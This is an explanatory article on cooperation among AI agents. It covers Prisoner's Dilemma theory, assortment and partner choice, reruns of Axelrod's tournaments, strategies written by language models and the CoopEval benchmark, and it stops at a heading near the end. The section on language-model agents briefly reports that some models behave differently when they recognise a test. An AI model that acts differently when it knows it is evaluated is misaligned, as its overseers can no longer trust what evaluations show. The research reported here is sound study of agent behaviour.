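# Cooperation among AI agents: whom they interact with and how they play

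## Whom an agent meets and how it plays: the two things being compared

An AI agent is a program that makes decisions and acts on them for a person or an organisation. As companies deploy more agents, these increasingly deal with agents that work for somebody else. Suppose a publisher's agent does document searches for a law firm's agent in exchange for translations. Each can do the work properly, which takes computing time, or send back something that looks finished but is worthless. Both gain if both do the work properly, but each gains more if it receives good work and sends back worthless work. Neither can inspect what it receives until it has sent its own part.

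Human traders face the same temptation, but laws, norms and institutions keep much of it in check. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli points out that AI agents mostly lack counterparts to these. Without them, whether the two agents deliver or cheat depends largely on the pairing rule and the per-round strategy. The pairing rule determines who meets whom, whether by chance, through a network of contacts, by the agents' own choice or through a platform. The per-round strategy is the rule by which an agent decides to deliver or cheat once it has a partner. A cheated agent can respond through its strategy, by cheating back next time, or through pairing, by finding another partner. Researchers have studied both responses, mostly in simulations, and the payoffs often limit what either can achieve.

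### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists describe the exchange as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-agent game in which each side cooperates (delivers) or defects (cheats) without knowing the other's choice. An agent receives T if it defects while its partner cooperates, R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S if it cooperates while its partner defects. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. A simpler version needs only two numbers, b and c, with b larger than c. An agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, while an agent that defects changes neither payoff.

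| Own choice | Partner's choice | Payoff | In b and c | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T | b | 3 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R | b − c | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | P | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S | −c | −1 |

In the two-number version, an agent gains exactly c by defecting, whether its partner cooperates or defects. In the general version, the gain can depend on what the partner does. Other orderings of the four payoffs produce other games.

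Now suppose the agents in a large population are paired at random and each plays once, and let p be the share that cooperates. A cooperator earns pb − c on average and a defector earns pb, so defectors earn c more at every value of p. In the example, if half the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.5 on average and a defector earns 1.5. In the replicator dynamics, a population model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common, cooperators therefore die out, and average earnings fall from 2 to 0.

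### Two ways past the dilemma

Suppose instead that two agents stay together. After each round they play another with probability w, the continuation probability, so that a partnership lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. One of them plays Tit-for-Tat: it cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. A partner that also plays Tit-for-Tat earns b − c in every round, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − w). A partner that always defects earns b once, and from then on both defect and earn nothing. Cooperation holds against permanent defection if

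(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, that is, if w ≥ c/b.

Suppose cooperating gives the partner a benefit of b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator. For cooperation to do at least as well as cheating, the chance of another round, w, must be at least one third. At w = 0.8, a cooperator gets 10 and a cheat gets 3. At w = 0.2, the cooperator gets only 2.5, so cheating is the better choice.

The other way past the dilemma leaves every meeting a single one and changes who meets whom. Let each agent have a share r of its meetings with its own type, and the rest with partners drawn at random. A cooperator then meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)p. The difference between these probabilities is r, the assortment. Average earnings are

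- for a cooperator, b[r + (1 − r)p] − c;
- for a defector, b(1 − r)p.

Subtracting the defector's payoff from the cooperator's leaves br − c, so cooperators do better if r > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is again one third. It doesn't depend on p, so it is the same even when cooperators are rare. If only one agent in ten cooperates and r is 0.5, a cooperator gets 0.65 and a defector gets 0.15. If r is 0.2, they get −0.16 and 0.24.

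*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) combines these two conditions with three others, for reputation, fixed networks (where the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, must exceed the number of neighbours) and competition between groups. Each of the five sets a minimum for b/c. Nowak derived the condition on r for biological relatives, but the algebra requires only that agents tend to meet others of their own type.

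The conditions w ≥ c/b and r > c/b are similar because in both cases an agent gives up c for certain and improves its chance of receiving b. In repeated play against Tit-for-Tat, the partner's future conduct depends on the agent's own, so cooperating now secures b in the next round if there is one, which has probability w. Under assortment, a cooperator's probability of having a cooperating partner is higher than a defector's by r, so the partner's type depends on the agent's conduct.

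Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, treat whom an agent meets and how it plays as cases of one principle. Cooperators must receive more help from others than defectors do, by enough to make up for what they lose by helping. Tit-for-Tat therefore creates a kind of assortment even when partners meet at random, because it returns cooperation to those who cooperate and defection to those who defect. In their thought experiment, two different genes each cause their carriers to help, and an experimenter always pairs a carrier of one with a carrier of the other, while defectors meet only defectors. Both genes spread, although neither ever helps a copy of itself. By the same logic, AI agents built on different models could sustain cooperation, provided that help reaches the agents that give it.

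The two routes differ at one point. The table below uses Nowak's payoff matrices with b = 3, c = 1 and w = r = 0.5, with the repeated game's payoffs converted to averages per round.

| Situation | Constant partner, w = 0.5 | Assortment, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator where nearly all cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defector where nearly all cooperate | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cooperator where nearly all defect | −0.5 | 0.5 |
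| Defector where nearly all defect | 0 | 0 |

A lone Tit-for-Tat player among defectors loses payoff by cooperating in the first round with each new partner and gets nothing back, however long the partnerships last. Permanent defection is therefore always stable in the repeated game. In the right-hand column, a rare cooperator still meets other cooperators half the time and comes out ahead. So repetition can protect cooperation that already exists, while enough assortment can also start it. With the same payoffs, Tit-for-Tat needs a foothold of half the population at w = 0.5 and one eighth at w = 0.8. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982), in *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, attributed the difficulty of explaining how some social behaviour begins to the tacit assumption that encounters are random. They thought random encounters were rare in nature.

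Passing the threshold for w does not guarantee much cooperation either. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) allowed a vast range of strategies to arise by mutation and found endless swings between cooperation and defection, with defection much more common. One cause is that unconditional cooperators earn just as much as the Tit-for-Tat players around them, so they can spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Cooperation became high when the model combined repetition with a small amount of assortment, so the two mechanisms can support each other.

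### Given and earned assortment

Cooperators can end up together without any agent acting to bring it about. For instance, agents on one company's servers may run the same program and meet mostly one another. This kind of assortment comes from location or similarity, but assortment can also come from conduct. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that know nothing about a new partner and can only stay or leave after each round. Unattached agents pair up at random, yet assortment still arises when cooperators leave defectors and stay with each other. Their partnerships last, while defectors keep returning to the pool of unattached agents, where they increasingly meet other defectors.

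The distinction matters for an agent that pursues its own reward. Where location alone decides whom agents meet, an agent that stops cooperating keeps its neighbours and saves c. The condition r > c/b then predicts which program will spread if operators copy the successful ones, but the individual agent has no reason to cooperate. Under earned assortment, an agent has a reason to cooperate because defecting changes whom it meets next. However, the theory is less convenient, because r now varies with the mix of strategies in the population and is no longer a fixed number to compare with c/b.

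The main pairing rules differ in how far conduct enters into them:

- Random matching draws each partner by chance, whatever anyone has done before.
- Partner selection lets agents choose, keep or leave partners themselves, on whatever information they have.
- Leaving is a minimal form of partner selection, in which an agent can end a partnership but has no say in who comes next.
- A fixed network gives each agent a set of neighbours and keeps it the same throughout.
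- Rewiring lets agents cut or form the links that determine their future partners.
- Routing gives the decision to a platform or program, which assigns tasks or partners to agents and may or may not take past conduct into account.

Keeping the same partner throughout, as in the calculation for Tit-for-Tat, is the opposite extreme from random matching. Between these extremes, much depends on the rule agents use to decide whether to stay with a partner or leave. The best-known rule, Out-for-Tat, stays with a partner until the partner defects, then leaves. Tit-for-Tat would instead stay and retaliate.

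### Two kinds of AI agent

An agent that uses reinforcement learning starts with no concept of cooperation and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise its own reward. In the model in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), each agent consists of a single number, its probability of cooperating. After each block of rounds, an update makes actions that preceded high rewards more likely. (The payoffs are those of the b and c game with c added to each, so the gap between cooperating and defecting is unchanged.) On average, this population learns to defect whether agents switch partners every round or keep the same partner throughout.

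In the second result, each agent cooperates with one fixed probability, so it cannot react to its partner's last move, and no agent in the population can play Tit-for-Tat. Keeping the same partner gives an agent no incentive to cooperate if that partner never responds to its moves. The result is therefore not evidence against repetition. In experiments with learning agents, it is essential to know which strategies the design allows before attributing a result to the pairing rule.

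A language-model agent is a large language model prompted to make decisions, such as whether to cooperate. Its training on an enormous amount of text makes its choices harder to interpret. Tilli argues that Prisoner's Dilemma experiments on such agents are weak evidence about how they would act in real dealings. The wording of a scenario can shift their choices even when the payoffs stay the same. Their training data probably includes the classic games, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. She also doubts that the models pursue goals consistently enough for "cooperation" to reflect any strategy, and she warns that cooperation that results only from incompetence could give false reassurance. That last objection rests on work from 2024 and, as she expects, will weaken as models become more capable. Greater capability does not remove the problems of wording and test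 recognition. She proposes measuring separate properties, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment to its own disadvantage, and using simulated games to check the predictions based on those measurements.

### Why pairing and strategy are hard to separate

Some experiments are designed to separate the choice of partner from how agents play. In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, the learning agents first observe one another, then commit to a partner, and only then act in ways that affect the payoff. Choosing a partner is still strategic, because an agent that walks away from a cheat punishes it, protects itself and changes the pool of partners for everyone else.

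A change in the pairing rule can also change which strategy is worth playing. Tit-for-Tat is an equilibrium of the repeated game when w is high enough, but Graser and colleagues show that it stops being one once partners can leave. A newcomer among Tit-for-Tat players can defect in the first round, leave before the partner retaliates, and do the same to the next partner. With b = 3 and c = 1, the newcomer earns 3 in every round, while Tit-for-Tat players who cooperate with each other earn 2. People seem to adapt to such conditions too. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates* reports an experiment in which researchers told one group of participants that they would keep the same partner for the rest of the study. They told the other group that after two games participants could switch partners, and could keep their current partner only if the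 partner agreed. Participants' wish to reciprocate and to punish varied with how easily they thought others could find a new partner. A comparison that changes the pairing rule but assumes that strategies stay the same may therefore misattribute part of the effect.

Finally, a pairing rule that responds to conduct has an effect only if agents differ in their conduct. In a two-round game between the learning agents of Russell and colleagues, a pair stays together only if both cooperate. An agent that cooperates in the first round tends to keep a cooperative partner and lose an uncooperative one. Its second-round partner is therefore more likely to cooperate than the partner of an agent that defected, by an amount equal to the variance of cooperation rates across the population. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero, and all partners are equally likely to cooperate.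 If half the agents always cooperate and half never do, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible value. A first-round cooperator then meets a cooperator in the second round with probability 0.75, and a first-round defector with probability 0.5.

Over both rounds, the gain from cooperating is b times the variance, minus 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the gain is −1.25 even in the most divided population, so learning still leads towards defection. By this formula, b would have to exceed 8c for the gain to be positive, which is stricter than the paper's stated condition of 4c. Longer games relax the condition because a good partnership has more rounds in which to produce benefits.

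Selection among partners may also reduce the variation it depends on. Foster and Kokko (2006) modelled a host species that favours the more cooperative members of a partner species. Choosiness and cooperation could both evolve at first, but choice tended to make the partners more alike. Once the partners hardly differed, the host had little to gain from choosing, and the arrangement often became unstable.

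## Playing the same partner repeatedly: what strategy achieves on its own

If nobody can choose or leave a partner, differences in how well agents do must come from how they play. The political scientist Robert Axelrod created these conditions in two computer tournaments in the early 1980s. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had each one play every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which most later experiments have kept, and the highest average score won. (They don't fit the b and c version of the game, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.)

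Tit-for-Tat won Axelrod's first tournament, which had 14 entries, and his second, which had 63 strategies, even though entrants in the second knew the earlier result. All matches in the first tournament had the same fixed length, so a program could exploit the known ending. For the second, Axelrod announced only that a match had a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, so the continuation probability w was about 0.997. That is far above 0.5, the lowest w at which cooperation holds against permanent defection with his payoffs.

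### Why Tit-for-Tat won

Tit-for-Tat cannot outscore its partner in any match, because it defects only after its partner has. It won on total score, earning close to 3 points a round with every program that would cooperate and losing little to the rest. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation when its partner does, it doesn't try to beat its partner, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

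In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving Fortran code and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won 63% of the repetitions and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could have produced a different winner. The field also suited Tit-for-Tat, because programs cooperated on 75% of moves and many entrants had designed theirs to resemble Tit-for-Tat or cooperate with it. Tit-for-Tat remained the most frequent winner when the researchers added up to four newer strategies. When they added all 209 newer strategies, computer-optimised ones took most of the top places, and Borufsen's program, the best of the original entries, came 16th.

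Other studies support this. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Tit-for-Tat never came first in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament of 176 strategies. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that the strategy's success depended on the tournament design, the criterion for success and the payoff values.

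### One accidental defection

Axelrod's programs also never made mistakes in carrying out a move. Suppose agents A and B both play Tit-for-Tat and A defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
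| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another accident may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to leave both defecting, at 1 point each. If accidents continue at a low rate, the average in a very long match falls to 2.25, the same as if both agents chose their moves by coin toss, and making accidents rarer only delays this decline.

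Generous Tit-for-Tat restores cooperation by randomly ignoring some of its partner's defections, say one in three. In round 4, B has a one-in-three chance of cooperating anyway, which would end the cycle of retaliation. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of ending it in round 5. On average there are two retaliations before cooperation returns, and the chance of more than four is about 13%.

Forgiveness makes an agent easier to exploit. A permanent defector scores about 2.3 points a round against this generous strategy, compared with barely more than 1 against Tit-for-Tat, though it could score 3 by cooperating. With these payoffs, an agent can forgive at most one defection in three without making occasional defection worthwhile for its partner. A single defection gains the partner 2 points immediately but loses it 3 in the next round if the agent retaliates.

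Knight and colleagues also reran Axelrod's field with a 1% chance that any move would flip. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves, and Tit-for-Tat lost first place. Borufsen's program, which resembles Tit-for-Tat but has routines for escaping alternating and mutual defection, came tenth, ahead of Tit-for-Tat. The winner cooperated on only 61% of moves, compared with 70% for Tit-for-Tat, so forgiveness was not the only way to do well in a mixed field with errors. The comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have built in error correction if the rules had included mistakes.

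### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, replaced Axelrod's human entrants with two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked for complete strategies in ordinary language, because earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time could fail to notice even an opponent that copied them. ChatGPT-4o then converted all the strategies into Python code. For each model and prompting style, the researchers collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. There were three prompting styles:

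- Default explains the game and asks for a strategy with one of these attitudes.
- Refine has the model criticise its Default strategy and rewrite it.
- Prose describes a situation such as a trade negotiation without using game theory terms, and the model adapts its answer to the game afterwards.

Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. To see which attitude would spread, Willis and colleagues simulated populations of twelve agents, each with a fixed attitude. For each match, both agents drew a random strategy from the set for their attitude. After every pair had played, the simulation copied one agent, favouring those with higher payoffs, and the copy replaced an agent picked at random. This continued until all twelve agents had the same attitude.

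Populations started either balanced, with four agents of each attitude, or with eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other attitudes. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs from the balanced start and 67% from the aggressive one. Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, in the order Default / Refine / Prose.

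| Model | Balanced start | Balanced, with errors | Aggressive start | Aggressive, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 / 19 / 13 | 16 / 28 / 23 | 66 / 49 / 35 | 59 / 63 / 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 16 / 14 | 15 / 37 / 17 | 36 / 50 / 41 | 41 / 60 / 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 23 / 5 | 24 / 29 / 28 | 12 / 59 / 32 | 60 / 62 / 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 21 / 24 | 20 / 36 / 40 | 24 / 56 / 65 | 61 / 73 / 77 |
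| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 27 / 19 | 31 / 32 / 36 | 36 / 62 / 60 | 63 / 66 / 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 4 / 12 | 14 / 25 / 31 | 22 / 28 / 46 | 52 / 60 / 66 |

Without errors, aggressive strategies took over less often than their starting share would predict, in every condition and for both old and new models. The cooperative and neutral strategies in the original study mostly resembled Tit-for-Tat and earned close to 3 points a round with one another. Aggressive strategies usually defected in the first round, and their partners retaliated. With ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, for instance, aggressive agents averaged about 2.1 points against cooperative agents, which earned 3.0 with one another.

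The length of the matches helps to explain this result. A Tit-for-Tat player loses one point by cooperating in the first round against a permanent defector, which is very little over a match of 1,000 rounds. Four Tit-for-Tat players among eight permanent defectors would average about 1.5 points a round, while the defectors would average about 1.0.

ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies came closest to an exception, with aggression taking over in 66% of runs from the aggressive start. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round against one another, while cooperative strategies earned only 1.55 against them, so aggression was the best reply to aggression. With GPT-5.4 Mini, aggressive strategies earned slightly less against one another than cooperative strategies earned against them, and aggression took over in only 22% of runs.

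### Which findings survived the change of models

Errors increased the aggressive share in all 18 combinations of model and prompt from the balanced start, and in 17 of 18 from the aggressive start. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make aggression easier to hide, since a partner can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. Even with errors and an aggressive majority at the start, most of the newer models' strategies did not raise the aggressive share above its starting level. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two exceptions among twelve combinations, but his results show three, all from Gemini models.

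Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies handled errors badly. Two of its cooperative Default strategies averaged 2.99 points a round against each other without errors and 2.07 with them. Errors appeared to affect Claude Sonnet 4.6 less. They reduced its cooperative takeovers by 6 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the older model, but the original study had too few runs to establish that the difference was real.

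Refine raised the aggressive share from the balanced start for all six models, though only slightly for GPT-5.4 Mini. Willis and colleagues regard this as a potential danger, because self-criticism made aggression more viable. However, it did so largely by making the aggressive strategies more cooperative. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1.0 points a round against one another under Default and 2.4 under Refine. A takeover by the refined strategies would therefore do much less harm than one would expect from the label "aggressive".

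A similar problem affects the extension's main result, that cooperative agents took over more often than aggressive or neutral ones in ten of twelve combinations from the balanced start without errors. Cooperative and neutral strategies play so similarly that chance largely decides which takes over. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Default, each took over in 49% of runs. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up on four Chinese models, found a cooperative lead in six of twelve combinations, or nine when a different model converted the strategies into code. In the main version of that test, aggressive agents never took over in more than 23% of runs. The evidence that aggressive agents do worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that cooperative agents do better than neutral ones.

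Comparisons between companies are less reliable. In the extension, each company's model coded its own strategies, so differences in coding skill may have affected the results. The follow-up used GPT-5.4 Mini to code everything and still found aggressive shares ranging from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro under Default. The survival of a cooperative tendency in groups of twelve also doesn't guarantee good results at scale. Zúñiga Bolívar points to an apparent conflict with *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where newer models led to worse outcomes for the population under a different selection process.

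### Models choosing each move themselves

A model that can write a good strategy may not follow one when it chooses move by move. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) in 30-round games against fixed programs. Some programs were generous, always cooperating after the model cooperated and sometimes after it defected. Others were extortionate, cooperating only some of the time after the model cooperated and never after it defected.

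Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with extortionate ones. Its cooperation rate was 93 points lower after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation, so it reciprocated but rarely forgave. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no such training, cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Reasoning training did not guarantee reciprocity, since Olmo-3-7B-Think barely distinguished between generous and extortionate partners.

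Jung and colleagues describe the tolerance of models such as Llama as "passive compliance" that leaves them open to exploitation. But tolerance can benefit an agent that has no alternative partner. The probabilities that define the harsher extortionate program imply that an agent that always cooperates with it scores about 1.9 points a round, while one that always defects scores 1. Retaliation could be worthwhile only if the partner might change its behaviour, which this program could not do.

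Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows why it sometimes failed to cooperate even with generous partners. It calculated the expected payoff of a single round, in which defection always gives the higher payoff, and ignored the effect on later rounds. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total widened its gap between generous and extortionate partners from 53 to 80 points, but had little effect on Llama.

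Forgiveness appears to be difficult more generally. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier studies in which both people and language models struggled to restore trust after a betrayal.

Behaviour near the end of a match depends partly on whether the prompt gives the number of rounds. When both players know which round is last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both have a reason to defect. The same reasoning then applies to the round before. People often cooperate until near the end and then defect. Jung and colleagues told their models the exact number of rounds but found a less regular pattern in groups of five playing ten-round matches. Some models defected early or switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

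Qwen3-235B, a larger model, showed a much clearer end effect in a different game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units and ten rounds in which to contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability. An equal split requires 2 units per player in every round. Qwen3-235B typically contributed its share for nine rounds and then stopped. In mixed groups that needed one more round of equal shares to reach the target, it contributed nothing in 92% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

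The same experiment tested whether models adapt to their partners. Each of five commercial models played alongside five fixed programs. When the programs always contributed nothing, the target was out of reach, and when they always contributed 4, they met it without the model's help. In both cases the model would have earned most by keeping everything, but none of the five consistently did. The models made the best possible play in only 186 of the 1,000 games with fixed partners, always in situations where the equal split was best.

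The models did respond to others, though. For four of them, partner type explained most of the variation in contributions, and some stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. But they did not adjust in the way that would have earned them the most.

Much of the cooperation seems to have been a default that the instructions could change. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of loss and contributing helped nobody. When the models were instructed that only their own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution in the no-risk case fell from about 21 units to almost zero, but Grok 4.20 still contributed nearly everything. A model that cooperates with copies of itself may therefore be following a default rather than reciprocating, and such games alone cannot distinguish the two.

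### When a partner cannot be replaced

In these repeated games, a cooperative agent can defend itself only by retaliating, which usually lowers both players' scores. In the evolutionary experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative Default strategies averaged 2.98 points a round with one another and 1.89 with aggressive partners. An agent stuck with an aggressive partner for 1,000 rounds would gain more than a point a round by switching to a cooperative one. The experiment does not allow agents to switch, so it cannot test whether a model would recognise when to leave.

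If agents could leave a match, aggressive agents might run out of partners, but they could also defect and leave before the partner retaliates. This tactic undermines Tit-for-Tat in the work of Graser and colleagues. In a 1,000-round match with one partner, the gain from a first defection hardly matters. The low shares of aggressive agents in these experiments therefore do not carry over to settings where agents can change partners freely.

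How agents are grouped may matter even when they cannot choose their partners. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in a population that formed a single group of six, and selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others in its group. When groups were drawn at random from a population of thirty, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, although the models behaved the same way in the game. Enlarging the population also changes how selection proceeds, so grouping may not explain the whole difference.

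## Constant partners against changing partners: the CoopEval benchmark

To measure how much a constant partner matters, an experiment has to keep the agents and the game the same and change only the conditions under which they meet. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models, testing them in six conditions. In one, the models play a single round. In another, they keep the same partner for many rounds. In two more, they get a new partner every round, along with a record of that partner's conduct. The last two are single-round games, one with a mediator and the other with a contract.

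### How the benchmark works

CoopEval tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each model was told to maximise its own points, in prompts that gave the actions neutral labels and never named the game. Each combination of models, game and condition ran three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

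There were four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma is the b and c game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus one point for everybody.
- In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2 and the other gets that same price minus 2.
- In the Public Goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and pays out equally to all three.
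- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

| Game | Each player's payoff if all cooperate | If all defect | Most a lone defector can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Public Goods | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Trust Game | 10 | 4 | 20 (partner), 6 (investor) |

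In the repeated conditions, the researchers told the models that another round would follow with probability w = 0.8 and showed them a record of the last three rounds. The researchers always ran 15 rounds, but gave later rounds less weight, according to how likely the game was to last that long. Under Repetition, the record covers rounds with the same partner. In the two reputation conditions, each model gets a new random partner every round. Under Reputation−, the record shows what the new partner did in its recent rounds and what its opponents did to it. Reputation+ adds what those opponents had done before, and what their own opponents had done.

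### Scores with constant and changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation. The table gives the averages, along with the results for each game converted to the same scale. The last column shows the score after simulated selection among the models.

| Condition | Average | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's Dilemma | Public Goods | Trust Game | After selection |
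|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 ± 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 ± 0.141 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.321 ± 0.138 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | not run |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 ± 0.097 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | not run |
| Mediation | 0.695 ± 0.082 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 ± 0.037 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.999 |

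In a single round with no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. A constant partner raised the average to 0.587, while changing partners with records raised it to 0.321 at most. The margins around these averages overlap, but they reflect differences between the games more than noise. Within each game, Repetition scored between 0.16 and 0.36 higher than Reputation−. Repetition also stayed ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the researchers varied w from 0.7 to 0.9 and the length of the record from two to four rounds. It always averaged at least 1.77 points a round, while neither reputation condition averaged more than 1.54.

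The models could use records when the payoffs were different. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so an agent's only reason not to cooperate is doubt that its partner will. Full cooperation gives 5 points. The models averaged 4.96 under Reputation− and 4.89 under Reputation+, compared with 4.79 under Repetition and 3.67 with no mechanism. Scores were lower under Reputation than under Repetition only in the games where an agent could gain by exploiting a cooperator.

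### Selection among the models

Users may switch from models that earn less to models that earn more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics. With no mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was. Under Repetition, selection raised the score from 0.587 to 0.992.

Each model's behaviour stays fixed in this test while its share of the population changes, and models that cooperate poorly lose share. In the repeated Traveller's Dilemma, for example, the final population earned the full 5 points, but Qwen3-30B would have earned only 2.7 against it. The 0.992 is therefore for a population that has lost its weakest cooperators. Operators who cannot control which models their agents meet should expect something closer to 0.587.

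The researchers could not run the selection test for reputation because it needs a fixed payoff for every pairing of models. When partners change, a model's payoff with one partner depends on how both of them played with others earlier, and therefore on the whole mix of models. So nobody knows whether selection would have restored cooperation under reputation or eliminated it.

### How reputation can sustain cooperation among strangers

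Helping a stranger can benefit the helper if others learn about it and help in return. Biologists and game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, describe its simplest form, in which each agent has an image score that rises when it helps and falls when it refuses. Agents help partners whose score is high enough. This strategy is stable against agents that never help if qb > c, where q is the probability of knowing a partner's score. With b = 3 and c = 1, q must exceed one third, the same threshold as for w and r.

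The weakness of image scores is that they don't distinguish punishing a defector from defecting. Suppose A cheats somebody, and B then meets A and refuses to help. C, who meets B next, sees only that B refused, so C refuses B and gets a refusal on its own record. One act of cheating can lead to a chain of refusals among agents that were all willing to cooperate.

An agent that cares about its score therefore has a reason to help A anyway. Agents that help everybody are called second-order free riders because they leave punishment to others. Like unconditional cooperators among Tit-for-Tat players, they can spread by chance and make it possible for defectors to spread too.

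The remedy is to judge a refusal to cooperate by whom the agent refused. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) compares four norms, which assign reputations as follows.

| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
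| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

B loses its good reputation under image score and shunning, but keeps it under simple standing and stern judging. Vallinder and Hughes report that theorists have identified eight norms that keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. Under all eight, a good agent can refuse a bad one without losing its good reputation.

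To apply such a norm, C must know that A had a bad reputation when B refused to cooperate with A. A's reputation depends on how A had treated others and whether they deserved it. Unlike Reputation−, Reputation+ includes this information, so its longer history should help in theory.

### What the theory guarantees

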